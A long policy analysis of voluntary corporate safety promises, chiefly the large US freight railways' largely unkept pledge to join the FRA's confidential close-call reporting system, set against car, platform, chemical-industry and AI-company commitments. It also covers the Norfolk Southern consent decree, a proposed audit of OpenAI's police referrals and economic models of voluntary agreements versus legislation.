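On 27 February, Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg wrote to each of the largest freight railways, asking them to join the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, a voluntary FRA programme in which workers report mistakes and near misses without risking punishment. Three days later Ian Jefferies, head of their trade group, the Association of American Railroads (AAR), replied that all seven had agreed. Two of them merged that April, leaving six. Vantuono's *AAR*, an article in the trade magazine Railway Age, reprints the letter and quotes Union Pacific's announcement that it was "proud to join".

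This was an informal assurance, but an unusually easy one to check, because the FRA publishes a list of members. It had no deadline.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer drives a train 12 mph over a temporary speed limit because the notice was confusing. Nobody is hurt, and no manager notices. If the railway found out, federal rules would normally require it to revoke her train-driving certificate for a time. She reports the mistake to NASA, which runs a similar reporting scheme for aviation. NASA removes her name and passes the report to a team of managers, union representatives and an FRA inspector. The team gets the notice rewritten, and she keeps her certificate.

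The protection does not apply if someone was hurt, hazardous material escaped or the worker broke the rules deliberately. It also does not cover anything a manager or an FRA inspector saw happen.

FRA figures in CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment* suggest that the system works. Accidents per million train miles fell by about 20% at railways after they joined, and by 3% over the same period at those that stayed out. But joining is voluntary, as it was with the chemical industry's Responsible Care, so some of the difference may come from the kind of railway that joins. Nearly all the members are passenger lines, small freight lines or heritage railways, so the result may not apply to a company with 20,000 miles of track.

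### Why the railways had stayed out

Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific ran the first trials of the Close Call Reporting System with the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) in 2007 and later left. By August 2022, only 23 of almost 800 American railways were taking part, none of them among the largest, according to Trains' *Class I railroads have yet to join Close Call Reporting System* (2023). The big companies said their own hotlines worked better. Unions said workers avoided those hotlines for fear of retribution (Fortune, 2024).

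In the same letter that promised to join, Jefferies asked for five changes:

- reports with enough detail for a railway to act on;
- faster delivery, since NASA held each report for at least 30 days;
- stronger guarantees that the FRA would keep the data confidential;
- a right to discipline workers who repeatedly used the system to escape punishment;
- wider sharing of the lessons across the industry.

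Some of these objections were fair. Members of the review teams in a later trial also complained that reports often lacked detail. The main dispute was over discipline. The AAR said that the aviation scheme lets an airline discipline a worker who reports the same violation twice within five years, and it wanted a similar rule. It also argued that workers could escape punishment by reporting incidents that the company already knew about. Vince Verna of the locomotive engineers' union told CBS News that railway representatives called the system a "get-out-of-jail-free" card. The unions replied that nobody who feared punishment would report anything.

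If the Association of American Railroads (AAR) described the aviation scheme correctly, its request was moderate. But the companies made the request in the same letter in which they agreed, so Buttigieg had obtained the start of a negotiation. His department presented this as a result, and in March 2023 it listed the railways' agreement as progress alongside a Senate bill.

One legal obstacle was easy to remove. In June 2023 the AAR asked the FRA to exempt the large railways from rules that would have forced them to punish workers who reported certain violations. The unions supported this, and the FRA has never refused such a request.

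### Who joined, and for how long

Five months after the promise, no large railway had joined. Norfolk Southern was the first to sign, in early 2024. In April, BNSF signed up its train dispatchers, who direct trains from a control centre.

| Railway | Workers covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Norfolk Southern, engineers and conductors | About 1,000, at three terminals | One-year trial from February 2024, extended to 11 August 2025 |
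| Norfolk Southern, dispatchers | No published figure | Trial extended to 11 August 2026 |
| BNSF, dispatchers | About 650 | One-year trial from April 2024, ended 30 September 2025 |
| Union Pacific, CSX, Canadian National, Canadian Pacific Kansas City | None | Never joined |

Norfolk Southern's chief executive, Alan Shaw, said he was proud that the company was the first large railway to "deliver on our promise" (SMART's *Joint safety initiative provides employees confidential forum to report safety issues*), though it had delivered a small part of that promise. Counting BNSF's dispatchers, the two trials with published figures covered about 1,650 people. That is between 1% and 2% of the large railways' workforce, which one member of the FRA's working group on the system put at 120,000.

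That working group of railway, union and government representatives was supposed to settle the remaining disagreements. In March 2025 the FRA disbanded it, telling members by email that they had "reached an impasse". BNSF's trial ended that September after two extensions of the talks failed to produce a new agreement, according to *C3RS pilot program to end at BNSF, but continue at NS* (2025), from the dispatchers' union, ATDA.

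On 24 August 2026, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating Railroads* still listed Norfolk Southern's trial, the only entry from a large freight railway. The trial may already have ended, since the only extension listed for train crews had expired a year earlier and the one for dispatchers 13 days earlier.

The trials were also too short to work well. The Federal Railroad Administration's (FRA) original trial had lasted five years. The FRA's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) does not name the railway it studied, but the details match Norfolk Southern's trial. Workers at the three terminals doubted that the system would protect them, and the number of reports varied widely between terminals. The evaluators thought one reason was that the railway had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year, so workers may have expected it to drop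 this one too.

TTD (2023), a federation of transport unions, saw the weakness of a voluntary promise early and asked the FRA to make the large railways take part in the system. The FRA instead proposed a different rule about the system in July 2025 and finished it in April 2026. Federal Railroad Administration's *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors* (2026) spares members from applying for exemptions, but it leaves joining voluntary and lets any railway leave. The rule makes the companies' promise easier to keep, though most of them showed no sign of keeping it.

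### The federal settlement with Norfolk Southern

The Justice Department sued Norfolk Southern in March 2023 under two pollution laws. In May 2024 the two sides proposed a consent decree, which Justice Department's *United States Reaches Over $310 Million Settlement with Norfolk Southern* describes. The company admitted no liability. It would pay:

- about $235 million for past and future cleanup costs;
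- about $30 million to monitor groundwater and streams for ten years;
- $25 million for medical checks and mental health care for residents and first responders;
- $15 million as a civil penalty;
- $6 million to restore two local streams.

The decree would also require Norfolk Southern to place bearing detectors about every 15 miles, lower the temperature that triggers an alarm, and add staff to read the data. The company would have to put heavier cars towards the front of long trains, apply the stricter rules for flammable liquids to more of its trains, and stop using its own older, thin-walled tank cars for flammable cargo. ENR, a construction magazine, reported that Norfolk Southern expected these changes to cost more than $200 million, though the decree doesn't fix that sum.

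These terms address the cause of the accident much more directly than the near-miss promise did. A worker's confidential report could conceivably have led someone to question the spacing of the detectors, but a requirement to place them every 15 miles sets the spacing whether or not anyone files a report.

The government got these terms without showing that the company had broken a rail safety rule. The Justice Department's *United States and Norfolk Southern Railroad Settlement Agreement* (2024) says that the railway did not appear to have broken one in a way that contributed to the derailment. No federal rule required bearing detectors. The government therefore used a pollution case to obtain something close to a safety rule, but it applies only to Norfolk Southern, so Union Pacific can still space its detectors as it likes.

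The Justice Department's *Consent Decree Between Plaintiff United States of America and Defendants* (2024) also lets officials check on the company. It covers regular reporting, the government's right to enter property and collect records, and stipulated penalties, which are fines agreed in advance for each kind of breach. Norfolk Southern could not excuse a failure by blaming a contractor, and the judge would settle disputes. If the company left a 25-mile gap between detectors, an official could find out from the records and demand a fine. By contrast, anyone can see that Union Pacific is missing from the FRA's list, but no official can do anything about it.

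The decree's opening pages mention other safety measures that Norfolk Southern had announced, including more than $1 billion of investment. These commitments are described as "outside this Consent Decree", so the court could not enforce them. However, the decree did formalise several earlier promises, including the health programme (Press Herald, 2024). After an accident, officials can usefully write the company promises that matter into an agreement that a judge can enforce.

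Until a judge signs the decree, the court can't punish the company for breaking the decree's safety terms. The Justice Department took public comments, which fill more than 1,100 pages, answered them, and asked the court to approve the decree in October 2024. Judge John Adams had still not ruled in March 2026, when he let two residents who distrust the soil testing join the case, which could delay his decision further (Bloomberg Law's *Ohio Derailment Soil Testing Skeptics Allowed Into US' Suit* (2026)). He does not seem to have approved the decree since. The cleanup went ahead anyway because the Environmental Protection Agency had ordered it within weeks of the derailment. The residents' chance to object is an advantage over a private deal, but it is also part of the reason for the delay.

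### The crew-size rule and the stalled bill

Buttigieg's department presented a rule on crew size as part of its response to the derailment, though the FRA had proposed it seven months earlier, in July 2022. The final rule, issued in April 2024, legally requires at least two crew members on most trains. It would not have helped in East Palestine, where the train had three people on board. The FRA had proposed a similar rule in 2016 and withdrawn it in 2019 under a different president, which is one reason the unions want the requirement in a statute.

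The Railway Safety Act would have written the railways' promise into law. Ohio's two senators, the Democrat Sherrod Brown and the Republican J.D. Vance, introduced the bill on 1 March 2023, the day before the railways made the promise. It would also have raised fines, tightened the rules for trains carrying hazardous materials and phased out weaker tank cars sooner. A Senate committee approved it that May, but the full Senate never voted on it, and the bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025. By comparison, Congress passed the right-to-know act less than two years after the Bhopal disaster.

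The industry lobbied against the bill. In March 2024 Buttigieg wrote to the AAR asking it to support the reforms instead (Fortune (2024)). Sam Graves, the Republican who chairs the House transport committee, wanted to wait for the safety board's final report. That was reasonable, but the report came out in July 2024, less than four months before an election, which left little time to pass the bill. Many Republicans also saw the bill as a favour to the unions because of its crew requirement.

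The bill returned in May 2026 with Donald Trump's support. Graves's committee voted 54 to 11 to add it to a large transport package, while Trump was seeking union support for Republicans in the midterm elections, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026). The existing transport law was due to expire on 30 September, and Congress does not seem to have passed the package since. In early October, *Rail Safety Reform Must Happen Before It's Too Late* (2026), an editorial in the West Virginia newspaper The Intelligencer, accused politicians of failing to act while railways made worthless promises.

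There is little direct evidence for the editorial's implication that the promises helped to stall the bill. On the day in May 2026 that the committee approved the package, the Association of American Railroads (2026) objected to its cost and to "extraneous mandates" unrelated to the causes of accidents like East Palestine. In March 2023, the association's statement on the 2022 safety figures called the past decade the safest ever. The industry could have made these arguments without promising anything, and by 2024 the near-miss promise would have been awkward to cite. That promise may have helped the companies in the first weeks, when public anger was greatest and the department was counting it as progress.

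The broken promise has since become an argument for legislation. In February 2026, a Republican and a Democratic congressman introduced a bill that would make every large freight railway join the near-miss system for two years, according to *AAR Gives Railway Safety Act the Cold Shoulder*. Two years is less than half the length of the FRA's original trial.

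## Which promises were kept, and what checking had to do with it

Of the 18 promises below, companies plainly broke only one, the large railways' promise to join the near-miss system. That count makes the record look better than it is, because outsiders can't tell whether companies kept six of the others.

| Promise | Deadline | Who outside could check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: apologise to Tumbler Ridge | None | Anyone | Kept |
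| Platforms: invest in GIFCT after Christchurch | None | Anyone | Kept |
| 20 carmakers: automatic braking on 95% of light vehicles | Production year from September 2022 | NHTSA, IIHS, Consumer Reports | Kept |
| Platforms: review most hate speech reports within a day | 24 hours per report | Anti-hate groups | Kept on average since 2017; YouTube's record disputed |
| X: review speeds promised to Ofcom | Quarterly reports | Ofcom, from X's own figures | Kept in the first quarter |
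| GM: about $51 million for road safety | Mostly five years | NHTSA, from GM's records | Kept at least in part |
| Chemical companies: safer, cleaner plants | End of 1999 for the codes | Researchers, from federal data | Partly kept: fewer accidents for a time, no less pollution than non-members |
| AI companies: eight commitments to Biden | None | Anyone, from what companies published | Partly kept: outsiders could confirm about half |
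| X: no edits by Grok on X that undress real people | January 2026 | Anyone with an account | Partly kept |
| OpenAI: transparency about reports to police | None | Anyone | Partly kept: one rounded total |
| Large railways: join the near-miss system | None | Anyone, from the FRA's list | Not kept: two small trials, four companies never joined |
| OpenAI: direct contacts with Canadian police | None | The police | Cannot be known |
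| OpenAI: review of previously flagged cases | None | Nobody | Cannot be known |
| X and xAI: safeguards for Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | At once | Users and regulators there | Cannot be known |
| Platforms: keep terrorist videos off their services | "Immediate" | Nobody | Cannot be known |
| Carmakers: automatic braking on heavier pickups and vans | September 2025 | IIHS | Cannot be known: no final count |
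| Carmakers: rear-seat reminders | 2025 model year | Anyone in a showroom, but nobody counts | Cannot be known, though probably kept |
| Six AI companies: the White House pledge | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Nobody yet | Too early |

Some of these outcomes are judgement calls. The proportions are also a poor guide to promises in general, because the cases are famous and four of the rows are about OpenAI.

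The last row gives the first deadlines for the September pledge, which the White House published on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By the end of January it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on 31 December.

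### Why some promises held

The carmakers' promise on braking, the hate speech code and X's promise to Ofcom all included a number, and the companies have largely kept them. But the railways broke a promise that was just as easy to count, and anyone could see this on the FRA's list. A number makes it possible to check whether a company kept its promise, but doesn't ensure that it will. Companies also help to choose the number. The carmakers agreed to a braking standard that suppliers could already meet, and the platforms agreed to review barely more than half of the reports they received. Some of the link between numbers and kept promises therefore probably exists because companies accept numbers they expect to reach.

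It also helps if someone outside has the data. IIHS could compare the carmakers' counts with cars it was crash-testing, and the anti-hate groups created their own data by reporting posts. OpenAI, by contrast, holds nearly all the data relevant to its promises to Canada, and even an official with legal powers has had trouble getting it. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents related to the shooting, and in late October it was contesting the order (The Canadian Press, 2026). Data that only a government holds is not much use to the public either. Federal reviews of new AI models are confidential, and in September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework behind them (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

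The chemical industry fits this explanation badly. The EPA published every large plant's toxic releases from the late 1980s, yet members of Responsible Care polluted no less than other companies. The programme's codes set no target to compare those figures with, and no one ranked the members every year. In the Philippines, anyone with a phone could have tested whether Grok still altered photos, but nobody seems to have published a result. Someone has to want to keep checking. IIHS did so for years because it is funded by car insurers, who pay for crashes.

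The best evidence that checking changes behaviour comes from the hate speech code. Most platforms removed fewer posts within a day when they did not know that anti-hate groups were testing them.

A simpler explanation is that companies keep promises that suit them. Chemical companies prevented accidents, which cost them money, but did less about legal pollution, which mostly did not. However, any kept promise can be said to have suited the company, so a fairer test is what the company was doing before anyone asked. Honda was already selling cars with automatic braking, and four platforms had founded GIFCT two years before Christchurch. Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific had tried the near-miss system and left it. From that evidence, a sceptical official could have predicted all three outcomes on the day each promise was made.

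The same official would have been wrong about Fiat Chrysler, which had automatic braking on 6% of its vehicles in 2017 and 96% in 2022. The official would also have been wrong about the platforms, which reviewed 40% of hate speech reports on time in 2016 and 90% in 2020, even though reviewing reports costs money and brings in none. In both cases, someone published results for each company by name.

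The last possible explanation is how long the threat of a law lasted. It fits the platforms, which improved fastest while Germany was adopting a law with large fines. It doesn't fit the braking promise, because half the carmakers had finished by 2020, although NHTSA had refused in January 2017 to start a rule and Congress did not order one until November 2021. It doesn't fit the railways either, because none of them joined in the months after East Palestine, even though a Senate committee approved a bill that the industry disliked.

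Whether a company acts probably depends most on what it wants, and regularly published results seem to matter most for companies that would otherwise delay. It is hard to separate the two effects cleanly in these cases because the promises with a good outside checker were mostly easy to keep. Nobody has yet tried good checking on a difficult promise about a company's internal decisions, such as a promise to call the police about a customer.

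### What larger studies found

Voluntary environmental programmes, in which companies agree to do more than the law requires, offer much bigger samples. In 2008, Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides combined the results of earlier studies and found that participants, on average, did not improve more than companies that had stayed out. An average can hide one good programme among several bad ones. It also cannot correct a flaw that the original studies share, and in most of them it was hard to separate a programme's effect from differences between the companies that chose to join and those that did not.

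*Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* found more encouraging results for ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a company's effects on the environment. Companies that adopt the standard can have an outside certifier check them. In a sample of thousands of American factories, the standard attracted companies that were already cleaner than others, and they improved further after adopting it. Evaluations of programmes without outside verification had mostly found no such improvement, and the study attributes the difference to verification.

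Responsible Care fits that conclusion poorly, because the American association made outside certification compulsory and neither accidents nor emissions changed measurably. Perhaps factories take certification more seriously when they seek it themselves, for instance to please a customer, than when their trade association requires it. What certifiers check may also matter, since in both schemes they look mainly at how a company manages its plants. The White House pledge gives its auditors a similarly narrow task.

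Reviews of eco-labels, which certify that a product is environmentally friendly, are also lukewarm. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* found only 37 relevant studies, of which 14 used methods likely to give credible results. Six of those 14 found environmental or social benefits. *How well do voluntary environmental programs really work*, a Resources article by the editors of a book of case studies, criticises researchers for mostly asking why companies join such programmes, and much less often what happened afterwards.

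All this research concerns standing programmes that companies could join over many years, so it applies only loosely to promises that a minister extracts in a week. Still, it is evidence against assuming that an outside certificate can substitute for a target.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

No court can enforce an informal assurance as such, but a company can still get into legal trouble for its public statements about one. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices. The commission does not need to prove intent to deceive, only that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices.

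In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. Facebook settled without paying a fine and accepted a 20-year order. The commission later concluded that the company had broken the order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept new privacy duties, which a judge approved the following year. It took eight years to turn a voluntary promise about privacy into an enforceable one.

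On 30 September, the day after the White House pledge, Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the commission was investigating the two companies, amid scrutiny of security incidents they had not previously disclosed. Two weeks later the commission sent both of them civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena for gathering evidence before a possible lawsuit, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) adds, from the same unnamed source, that each demand is more than 50 pages long. The commission wants documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials, because a deception case compares what a company told the public with what it did. It also plans to make senior executives testify. It has not accused either company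 of breaking the law.

How much this route can do for a promise like OpenAI's depends partly on whether the promise describes current practice or future action. OpenAI stated in April that it notifies the police of imminent and credible risks. That is a claim about what it does now, so its own records could show it to be false. O'Leary's promise to keep strengthening the criteria is about the future, so it could not be disproved in the same way.

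Deception law also protects customers choosing a product, while a police referral mostly protects other people, such as the pupils in Tumbler Ridge. The commission could more easily act against OpenAI for reporting users to the police when its privacy policy doesn't allow it than for reporting too few. A first case usually ends in an order, with fines only if the company breaks it, so the initial penalty for a false statement can be small.

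If the commission punishes precise claims and leaves vague ones alone, lawyers will advise companies to be vague. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and forbidding false statements about it. The commission's members are also presidential appointees, so whether they pursue companies whose pledge the president signed may partly depend on politics.

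Canada's Competition Act bans misleading claims that promote a product or business. A letter to a minister probably doesn't count as promotion, but OpenAI's public posts about safety might.

### A promise on police referrals that outsiders could check

O'Leary's letter promised transparency about OpenAI's reports to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page still has no figure for those reports, but in a post on 30 October the company disclosed more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company also promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027.

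This is progress, but the number is hard to use. It is a worldwide total, with no breakdown by country and no figures for earlier quarters, so readers can't tell whether 200 is a lot or whether referrals rose after OpenAI loosened its criteria. OpenAI did not commit to repeating the count, and it will choose what data goes into the new report.

A promise that outsiders could check might read as follows:

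> By 31 March 2027, and every six months after that, OpenAI will publish four numbers for accounts in Canada: how many its systems flagged for possible violence against others, how many its staff reviewed, how many they investigated in depth, and how many they reported to police. An auditor approved by the Privacy Commissioner will read 200 randomly chosen accounts that staff reviewed but did not report, every account that an employee wanted to report but the company did not, and every account the company reported. The auditor will publish how often it disagreed with OpenAI's decision in each group. OpenAI will publish any change to its criteria, with reasons, within 30 days.

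None of this counting would be new to OpenAI. The four numbers follow the stages it described in April, in which a flagged conversation moves from software to trained reviewers and then, in a few cases, to a deeper investigation. OpenAI already reports government requests in a similar way, listing how many it received, how many led it to disclose data and how many accounts the data came from. It promised to count accounts because a count of reports can mislead. In its child safety report, OpenAI warns that it may send several reports about one user or the same picture.

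The second group matters most because a random sample can easily miss a single important account. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that staff review 10,000 accounts in six months and leave nearly all of them unreported. A random sample of 200 has a 2% chance of including any particular account. Even if the auditor found no mistakes in the sample, up to about 150 of the 10,000 decisions could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. Random sampling would probably have missed Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, but the auditor would certainly have read it as part of the second group because some employees wanted to report it. OpenAI could shrink this group by discouraging staff from recording their objections, so the auditor would have to watch for a sudden fall in its size.

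Publishing the four numbers would barely affect users' privacy, except in small places. Canada's share of 200 referrals a quarter may be only a handful, and if OpenAI reported one person and named a small-town police force, the neighbours might guess who it was. Bill C-34 would normally make both the total and the names of the forces public, so the commission would need to withhold the names when the numbers are low.

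The audit would intrude more on users' privacy. Strangers would read conversations in which people describe their grudges, illnesses and fantasies, and most of those people would never have hurt anyone. OpenAI's staff have already read these conversations, so the audit would add a reader without exposing anyone new. The auditor could work inside OpenAI's secure systems, with names removed and no right to copy anything. If the auditor found a user who seemed dangerous and whom OpenAI had not reported, it would probably be best to send the case back to OpenAI for a second look, because an auditor who could call the police directly would become a second monitor of private conversations.

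The auditor also has to read the accounts that OpenAI did report, or the audit would push the company to report more people. OpenAI wrote that its referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to a news report about an arrest in Brazil, which Rijo describes. OpenAI had told the FBI about a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and the FBI told the Brazilian government. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and barred him from approaching the boy. He may well have been dangerous, but his lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Counting referrals would not show whether OpenAI was right to make this one. Only someone who had read both sides of the conversation could judge that.

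## Whether a deal delays, replaces or leads to a law

OpenAI has little reason to accept an outside audit of its police referrals unless refusing could hurt it. In most of these cases, the threat to the company was a law or a recall. Economists have worked out how much a company should be willing to promise to avoid either.

### What a company will pay to avoid a law

Segerson and Miceli modelled a polluting company that must choose between a voluntary agreement with a regulator and the risk of legislation, first in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and then in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). If the company refuses the agreement, its expected cost is the chance of the law passing multiplied by what the law would cost it. If a law would cost $100 million and has a 40% chance of passing, the company gains from any agreement that prevents the law and costs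 less than $40 million. If the chance is 10%, the limit falls to $10 million.

A certain promise can suit both the company and the public, even if it is milder than the law it replaces. Suppose the law has a 40% chance of passing and would make the company cut 100 tonnes of pollution at a cost of $100 million. The company's expected cost is then $40 million. If the first tonnes are the cheapest, so that cutting half as much costs a quarter as much, the company could cut 63 tonnes for that $40 million. The public would get 63 tonnes for certain instead of an average of 40.

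The government's limit is lower. In the version of the model in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010), the government accepts any deal better than what it expects from the legislature. If it counts only tonnes, it accepts anything above 40, and 40 tonnes would cost the company only $16 million. It may accept slightly less, because a deal saves the effort of passing a law. The deal can therefore fall anywhere between about 40 and 63 tonnes. Solomon had to meet OpenAI's executives to learn how their referral policy worked, so he was poorly placed to know how much the company would concede.

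In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett model a public that can campaign for a law. Campaigning is expensive, so a company can clean up just enough to make it not worthwhile. Suppose a law would be worth $50 million to the people living near a plant, and winning it would cost them $20 million. If the company voluntarily does $31 million worth of good, the law would add only $19 million, so the neighbours don't campaign. They are slightly better off than if they had campaigned and won, which would have left them with $30 million. Maxwell and colleagues also found that companies cut toxic releases more in American states where conservation groups had more members.

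A deal can weaken once the threat of a law fades. A company that promised $40 million when a law had a 40% chance of passing has no reason, on these numbers, to keep paying once that chance falls to 10%. How much this matters depends on when the company spends the money. A carmaker that has redesigned a model around a radar has already spent most of it and is unlikely to remove the radar. OpenAI pays its reviewers every month, so it can reconsider its police referrals whenever ministers lose interest.

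The railways fit the model fairly well. They promised to join the near-miss system the day after senators introduced a rail safety bill, and BNSF's trial ended eight months after the bill died. The dispute with the unions over discipline is another, possibly better, explanation.

Automatic braking doesn't fit this pattern well, since the carmakers kept installing the brakes after NHTSA had refused to start a rule. Fleckinger and Glachant's model helps to explain why. They count only the effort that goes beyond what a company would find profitable anyway, and much of the promised braking was probably profitable anyway because it helped to sell cars.

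### What checking and an automatic trigger change

The $40 million ceiling applies only if the government is sure to notice a broken promise. If outsiders have a one-in-four chance of noticing, and a law then has a 40% chance of passing, the company's expected cost of breaking the promise falls to $10 million. That is the same reduction as if the government were sure to notice but the chance of a law fell from 40% to 10%. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's promise to review old cases, except that the chance of anyone noticing a breach is close to zero.

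A law that is further off is also a weaker threat. If a law would cost a company $100 million eight years from now, and the company discounts future costs at 10% a year, that is equivalent to about $47 million today. If the law has a 40% chance of passing, the company would accept a deal costing at most about $19 million to avoid it. Eight years is roughly how long American carmakers had between Congress's order for a braking rule and the original deadline for complying with it.

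Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, models a non-binding agreement in which the only punishment for breaking a promise is a later law. In this model, a company that cares little about the future may sign without intending to comply, just to delay the law.

Glachant adds lobbying, which affects the bargain in two ways. A company will promise more to avoid paying both to fight a bill and to comply with whatever passes. If promises were perfectly enforceable, a deal would always do better than the diluted law a lobbied legislature would pass. But lobbying also weakens the law, which makes it a poor punishment for breaking a promise. When legislators mostly resist lobbying, Glachant finds that a deal is better than a law with a patient company and worse with an impatient one. When lobbying works well, a deal is better with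 an impatient company and worse with a patient one. An impatient company cares little about future punishment, so the law's weakness as a threat matters less than its poor quality.

A government can also decide in advance what happens if a company breaks its promise. Segerson and Wu (2003), in *Voluntary Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control*, studied farmers whose fields drain into a lake. The regulator sets a limit on the lake's pollution and leaves the farmers alone as long as they meet it. If they miss it, a tax follows automatically. Because the legislature doesn't have to act after a promise fails, a company deciding whether to keep its promise can put the probability of the penalty at close to 100%.

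The penalty for breaking a promise has to make breaking it worse than keeping it. Suppose that staying within the limit costs a single farmer $100 a year. If he misses it, he must pay for the same clean-up from the next year on, plus an annual tax. Ignoring the limit saves him $100 in the first year and costs him the tax in every later year. With a discount rate of 10%, the tax has to exceed $10 a year to make him comply from the start. If there is no tax and he only has to do the clean-up he had promised, he does best to miss the limit and save the first year's $100.

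By this reasoning, threatening a company with a law that requires only what it has already promised is a mistake, because the company loses nothing by waiting for the law. When Fraser threatened OpenAI with legislation, the ministers never said what the law would contain if the company's changes were inadequate.

Parliament could add a clause to Bill C-34 that requires companies to report dangerous users to the police, with fines for those that don't. The clause would take effect on a fixed date for any company that had not published its referral figures and passed an outside audit. The condition should not be a number of referrals, since a company could reach any number by reporting harmless people. Segerson and Wu's work on farm pollution also suggests judging each company separately, because when several farmers share one limit, each may leave the work to the others. One way of setting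 the tax prevents this, but it could still result in nobody doing anything. A regulator can easily see which chatbot company failed to publish a report, whereas a lake's pollution is hard to trace to one farm.

A joint agreement can work even when some companies stay out. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2000) found that under the threat of an industry-wide tax, some companies still have a reason to join while others free-ride. Responsible Care looked similar, since most small chemical firms never joined.

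### Whether promises make people want a law less

The model assumes that the company can't affect the chance of a law, but a promise may lower that chance by persuading people that the problem is being dealt with. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this on three groups that can press for environmental rules: voters, activists reached with the help of the American bird conservation society Audubon, and government officials. In each experiment, they described companies' voluntary programmes and measured support for strict regulation. Fairly modest programmes reduced that support in all three groups, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

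In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) ran two experiments with more than 2,800 people chosen to represent the American public and found much less crowding out.

| Experiment | What participants read | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Coca-Cola | Its pledges on plastic waste | No significant change in support for bottle-deposit laws |
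| Walmart | Its efforts to limit insecticides that harm bees | Up about 3 points out of 100 |
| Repeat of Malhotra and colleagues' test | A promise by the whole industry | None in the full sample; down less than 2 points among people who passed a check on the experiment |

The rise in the Walmart experiment was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation, even though Kim and colleagues had chosen an obscure subject, added arguments against regulation and brought in an environmental charity to vouch for Walmart, all to make opinions easier to move. They think two effects nearly cancelled out. People who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think the problem was already being solved, but also less likely to expect the company to fight a law.

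The two papers disagree about the public, but Kim and colleagues did not test activists or officials. They also say their results show little about whether voluntary efforts help companies when they lobby regulators directly. Direct lobbying may matter more than public opinion after an accident. A few hundred people in a legislature, a regulator or a campaign group decide which problem to work on next, and a promise gives them a reason to work on a different problem.

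In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, which includes officials of this kind, a company that acts before the government asks leaves the public worse off than if it had waited. Early action gives the government less to gain from a fight in the legislature, so the government puts less effort into winning one, and the company can offer less in any later negotiation. If the government could legislate but not make deals, the same early action would leave the public better off. These results assume that more government effort makes a law more likely to pass. If it makes the law stricter instead, early action neither helps nor harms the public.

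*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found broad support for AI regulation, and people who trusted technology companies wanted it about as much as people who did not. A promise that only improves OpenAI's image might therefore do little to weaken that support. But people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive, so a promise that made chatbots seem safer could still weaken it. None of these experiments put people in the position of Canadians in February 2026, who had just learned about eight deaths and a banned account.

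### Three paths from a promise to a law

After a deal, a law may come late or never, it may copy what the company promised, or it may pass despite the deal and be stricter. Several cases fit more than one of these outcomes.

| Promise | Made | What happened to the law | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM, road safety spending | December 1994 | The government dropped its attempt to force a recall | Never came |
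| Large railways, near-miss system | March 2023 | The rail safety bill died in January 2025 and returned in May 2026, without passing | Delayed |
| Carmakers, automatic braking | March 2016 | NHTSA refused a rule in January 2017, Congress ordered one in November 2021, and the final rule came in 2024 | Delayed, then stronger |
| Carmakers, rear-seat reminders | September 2019 | Congress ordered much the same chime in November 2021; the rule is overdue | Template |
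| AI companies, safety frameworks | From 2023 | California made large developers follow their own frameworks in September 2025 | Template |
| Platforms, one-hour removal of terrorist content (an EU request) | March 2018 | The Commission proposed a binding hour that September, and the EU passed it in April 2021 | Template |
| Platforms, EU hate speech code | May 2016 | Germany passed a law with large fines in June 2017; the EU tied the code to the Digital Services Act in January 2025 | Stronger in Germany, template in the EU |
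| Chemical companies, Responsible Care | 1988 | Congress ordered new safety rules in November 1990 | Stronger |
| X and xAI, Grok's images | January 2026 | An EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect in December 2026 | Stronger in the EU |
| OpenAI, letter to Canada | February 2026 | The government tabled C-34 in June; it is still in committee | Undecided, with parts that resemble the letter |
| Six AI companies, White House pledge | September 2026 | Cruz blocked Warner's bill on the same day | Too early |

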